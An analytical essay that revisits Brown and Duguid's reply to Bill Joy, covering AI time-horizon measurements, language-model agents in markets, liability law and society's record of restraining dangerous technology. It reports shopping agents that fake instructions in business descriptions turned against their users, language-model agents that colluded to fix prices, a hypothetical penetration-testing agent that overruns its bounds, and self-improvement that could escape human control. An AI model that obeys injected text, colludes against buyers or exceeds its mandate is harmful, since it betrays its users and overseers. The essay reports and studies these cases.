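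In the longer version, Brown and Duguid support their view with a rating by experts at Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT. On a scale from zero to five, the experts collectively gave a zero to the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings". Nobody could know from experience with the robots of 2000 that this would never happen, so the rating is better evidence of how remote such machines seemed to the people who built robots.

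The claim about language has proved wrong. Language models can converse and write programs far beyond the ability of a five-year-old. They have never had the social life that Brown and Duguid thought a machine would need, but they have learned from enormous amounts of text written by people who have. Brown and Duguid may have been right that common sense comes from social life, but wrong that a machine has to take part in that life to acquire it.

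METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures models' ability by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the longest horizon was about five hours in January 2026, and that a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year already looked too low by March. A newer model had reached about 12 hours by then, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra estimated that the horizon doubled a little under twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

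The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

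Models also do worse when a task depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Brown and Duguid described a similar gap, but in tasks that a five-year-old can do, and designing an evaluation is much harder. One reason for the gap is that developers can more easily train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but the gap may not last.

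Brown and Duguid added a new introduction to the chapter in the 2017 edition, years before people could use language models to do their shopping. Duguid does not appear to have published anything about language-model agents since.

### Agents in the market

The chapter's warnings about loyalty, opacity and responsibility mostly still hold despite its failed forecast, because a capable bot can still serve the wrong person. Researchers can now test some of these warnings directly, because language models can negotiate. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which one agent shops for each customer and another sells for each business. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating, and the shopping agent had to search, ask questions, consider offers and pay.

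The customer's gain from an order was V × F − P, where V is the value of the right meal, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If the average meal costs $20, a suitable one for $18 brings a gain of $22, while an $18 meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating brings a loss of $18.

When the shopping agents received the three best-matching businesses, two of the models came very close to the best possible result. Readers of *Agents and Angels* would hardly have expected this. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

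Every model also tended to accept the first offer. First proposals won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and even where this tendency was weakest, the third proposal won only 13 percent of the time. A restaurant in this market could gain more by answering quickly than by charging less, whereas Brown and Duguid had worried that bots would reduce competition to price.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat by claiming false awards, inventing happy customers, or adding text to their descriptions that looked like a system instruction to choose them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the cheat, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all the tricks. Brown and Duguid had asked how a user could know that an agent had not become a "double agent", and in this experiment a stranger could turn an agent against its user with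 a few sentences. The difference between models suggests that developers can reduce the danger, but ordinary customers can't easily tell which kind of agent they are using. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and nobody in this invented market could learn from a bad purchase, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real shops.

At MIT, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. In results published in 2025, warm agents did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Brown and Duguid had expected bots to handle only the explicit side of bargaining. These agents had also picked up some of the manners, but that does not show that an agent will protect a relationship when doing so means giving something up.

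Agents have even formed a cartel. In experiments from 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers, and the models settled above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs had several models run rival vending machines in a simulation and told them to make as much money as possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on common prices. Like the bots at IBM and MIT that had ruined sellers, these agents pursued a narrow goal at other people's expense, as the chapter warned, in this case by overcharging buyers.

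A cartel is an odd test of whether machines threaten society, because selling drinks at an agreed price takes little social skill and the self-copying machines that Joy feared would need none.

### Judgement and liability

Agents still have trouble with sensible disobedience, as the shopping agents showed when they obeyed a cheat's fake instructions. This weakness could matter far more in other work. For example, a company might ask an agent to practise breaking into a simulated network that somebody has connected to the Internet by mistake. A human tester who found signs of a real business would probably stop and ask somebody. An agent that stuck to its instructions would carry on, and the more technical skill it had, the more damage it could do. Brown and Duguid expected delegation to fail in cases like this.

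People can also build rules around a bot instead of relying on its judgement. *The Lives of Bots*, a study of Wikipedia, describes how one bot became part of the encyclopedia's community and how people negotiate the rules for such programs. Brown and Duguid recommended a similar approach.

Brown and Duguid asked whether a customer harmed by Shallow Red, a customer-service chatbot of the 1990s, could sue it, and if not, whether the programmer or the company should be responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's statement that travellers could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about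 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

That ruling does not bind other courts, but legislators have moved in the same direction. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product whose manufacturer is liable for defects. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the injured person shows that it is likely.

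Such rules work best when one company runs the bot, as Air Canada did. Suppose instead that a shopping agent empties a customer's account because of an instruction hidden in a restaurant's menu. The restaurant is the obvious culprit, but if nobody can find it, the customer, the marketplace and the agent's developer are left to argue over the loss, and perhaps none of them can explain why the agent paid.

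## Does society restrain dangerous technology in time?

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. Joy doubted that society could act before then. Brown and Duguid answered him in 2000 with examples that can now be judged against another 25 years of history.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Homes still do not have their own nuclear reactors, and there are far fewer nuclear power stations than forecasters once expected. The United States had 94 working reactors in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2000. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s, to around 9 percent.

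Brown and Duguid gave protesters and regulators much of the credit for restraining nuclear power, and China's record fits that explanation. Protest is difficult there and the state finances construction, and the country went from three reactors in 2000 to nearly 60 by 2025. But price mattered as well. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until 2019 and closed because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, agreed in 2024 to restart it because Microsoft wanted the electricity.

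Nuclear weapons are the harder test because Joy took his comparison from the arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when the Federation of American Scientists estimates it reached about 70,000. It has since fallen to about 12,000. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China's stock has roughly doubled since 2020.

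Society did much better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Kennedy's warning is a better example of a self-unfulfilling prophecy than Malthus's, because governments shared his fear and negotiated a treaty to prevent the spread.

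The treaty works by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count. Joy argued that the new technologies would need no such materials. The world also survived 18 years of growing arsenals after 1968 because a warhead in a silo does no harm until somebody fires it. Society would not have that long to restrain a machine or germ that copies itself.

### Modified crops

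The revolt against genetically modified crops, which looked powerful in 2000, turned out to be regional. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them that year and more than 200 million in 2023, by industry counts. Over 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and cotton is now modified. The European Union allows farmers to grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, though it imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

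Campaigners did win outright against sterile seeds, which Monsanto had already stopped researching when the reply came out. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) mentions that the activist organisation now called the ETC Group played a central role in opposing them. No company has ever sold such seeds, so they are about the closest of the reply's examples to relinquishment. Campaigners had a good reason to object, because farmers who save seed would have had to buy it every year. But a plant with sterile seeds can't spread, so the campaigners stopped a design that would have limited self-replication, the property Joy feared most.

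Genetically modified crops are weak evidence about how society handles dangerous technology. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that food from them was less safe than food from other crops. Europe therefore mostly restricted a harmless technology, and America's enthusiasm for it did not test whether society can stop a catastrophe.

### Nanotechnology

Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines in Joy's essay, but restraint does not appear to be the reason, because research funding grew after his warning. Funding for the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million by 2004, according to Bennett and Sarewitz. Over the initiative's first four years, the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology, less than 0.4 percent of the $2.7 billion the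 government spent on the field.

Press mentions of nanotechnology more than doubled in 2000, and Bennett and Sarewitz think Joy's essay may have contributed as much to the increase as the new funding. Some researchers responded to the essay by arguing that self-replicating nanomachines were impossible, and others by arguing that nobody could stop the research. Mikhail Roco, who directed the initiative, and Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, were especially hostile to Drexler's ideas.

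Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that the critics had a motive for calling self-replicating machines impossible. If such machines could run out of control, giving up some research would be sensible, and scientists could not accept that. "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible," they write. They admit this is speculation, and the critics could still have been right even if their motive was bad. The critics' hostility may also have kept money away from Drexler's machines. That would be a form of restraint, although it came from people protecting a research programme rather than from a worried public.

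Technical difficulty explains more than social restraint does. In a Foreign Affairs article that the blog Afflictor quotes, the MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld wrote that the self-reproducing assemblers under development needed external power and materials that do not occur in nature. Merkle had predicted much the same dependence. Nanotechnology therefore supports Brown and Duguid's complaint that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", but it provides almost no evidence about whether society can restrain dangerous technology.

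### Joy's later views

Joy came to worry more about biology. In *How much do we need to know?*, a New Scientist interview (Huang, 2006), he still wanted to limit access to information and technologies that could give malicious individuals unprecedented power. He was also working on defences, and his venture capital firm had announced a $200 million fund for protection against pandemics and bioterrorism.

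In a 2017 interview for the magazine Backchannel, the journalist Steven Levy asked Joy whether AI threatened humanity. Joy said AI carried clear risks, but he thought the most dangerous nanotechnology was now genetic, because it is compatible with human biology and can be contagious. He called the gene-editing tool CRISPR "almost shockingly powerful". On AI he said, "I don't know how to slow the thing down". He had decided to invent things people needed, such as improved batteries, because he was better at that than at lobbying.

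Joy's answer supports Brown and Duguid's warning against relying on principled individuals. But it also poses a problem for them, because Joy had called for inspections and treaties in 2000, and by 2017 no government had set up anything like them for AI.

### Rules for AI

Governments have done more since then. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

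These laws are close to what Brown and Duguid wanted. They steer a technology while leaving companies free to build it, and they give the public information to act on. They are also mild, since New York, for example, can fine a company only up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest.

California has been much firmer with driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so the regulator acted before a disaster. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the cars were still giving more than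 half a million rides a week on city streets.

A driverless car is about as easy to restrain as a power station, because it needs a permit, it drives in public, and the police can see what it does. An AI model that a company uses only inside its own offices has none of these features. The ban followed alarming behaviour rather than a high rate of injury. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The state may still have been right, because a car that ignores a closed road could cause a rare but terrible crash.

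At the national level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 companies signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could start work before anyone has settled what they should check. A company that goes back on its commitments will not have broken the law.

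Competition gives companies a reason to change their minds, and it already limits what outsiders can learn. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies. Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Keeping a valuable technique secret is normal business and may even slow its spread. But Brown and Duguid had expected competing researchers to watch one another closely, and here competition gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence from them.

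Rivalry between countries makes a pause even harder. A government that slows its own companies has to worry that other countries will get ahead, much as the makers of the atomic bomb worried about Germany. It can't check whether those countries are keeping an agreement by tracking uranium, although the large data centres that train today's leading models would be much easier to find than the small laboratories Joy described.

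### Law and the speed of AI

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows roughly tenfold in a year, so if models can complete five-hour tasks one January, they will be able to complete tasks of about 50 hours the next.

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect a little over a year later. If the trend holds, the length of task that AI can complete will grow somewhat more than tenfold between the signing and the law taking effect.

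The recorded horizons grew more slowly than this, from about five hours in January 2026 to 27 hours in November. That is a little over fivefold in ten months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have given nearly sevenfold. But METR had switched to new and harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with the early years of the trend. It matters less for 2026, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose fairly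 steadily each time task length was multiplied by the same factor.

The figures from inside companies are a bigger problem for the comparison. Naam calculates that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026 for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, so OpenAI's estimate must have been about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. If everyday work is the better guide, lawmakers have more time than METR's tests suggest.

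New York's delay was also a choice. SB 53 took effect about three months after its signature, less time than one doubling takes, though it was California's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A law also does not go out of date every time a model improves. The duty to report an incident within 72 hours will still apply to a model ten times as capable, and will matter more. Rapid progress most weakens rules that name particular abilities and rules that legislators write only after they have seen the harm.

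### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best current case that society has time in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the Internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species. Brown and Duguid had likewise objected to a mistake that optimists and pessimists shared.

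Narayanan explained the argument in a 2025 episode of the podcast Poets & Thinkers. A technology goes through four stages: invention, the development of products, early use, and the adaptation of whole organisations. The first factory owners to get electricity replaced a big steam engine with a big electric one and gained little. The gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers. AI models may improve in months, but hospitals and companies will not reorganise that quickly. Narayanan does not mention Duguid. He traces the framework to Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, and takes the factory example from the economist Paul David.

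Slow adoption is mainly an argument about jobs and the economy. A criminal can misuse a model without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they argue separately that trying to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands is brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society. This resembles Brown and Duguid's advice to change the conditions that a replicator needs.

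Their reassurance depends on policymakers investing heavily in resilience. Otherwise, they write, policymakers will face "extraordinary actions" later that would be more onerous and less effective. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that institutions will have to respond nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. So far, the laws in California and New York mostly produce information, which helps but doesn't by itself make a hospital's computers harder to attack.

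A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow and that benchmarks often exaggerate how useful a model is, but objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That could be true even if the change took 50 years, so the objection works better against the word "normal" than against the claim about how long change will take. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that, in an ideal world, "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for their own essay.

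### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there is very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would choose to keep over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

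Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. It is Joy's self-replication, except that each copy is meant to be better than the last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

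The forecast draws on several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, once adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the new case for 2027 is much weaker.

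The group has been open about its mixed forecasting record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent. The size of the speed-up in the METR estimate then surprised them. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of one that large by November 2026.

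Narayanan has replied to forecasts like this one by pointing to programmers. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations supports him for now.

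The argument that people will still be needed for the work in between is serious, but the rest of the case for slow adoption does little to support it. Slow adoption protects society from a technology that has to win over customers, workers and regulators. An AI company that uses its own models for its own research has to persuade only its own staff, and Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code it merged. Nobody has shown that the argument will hold for the next generation of models.

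Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This is a narrower form of Joy's relinquishment and has the same verification problem. Narayanan rejects their timetable, but he also thinks fully automated self-improvement could end human control. He calls it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act forbids fully automated self-improvement.
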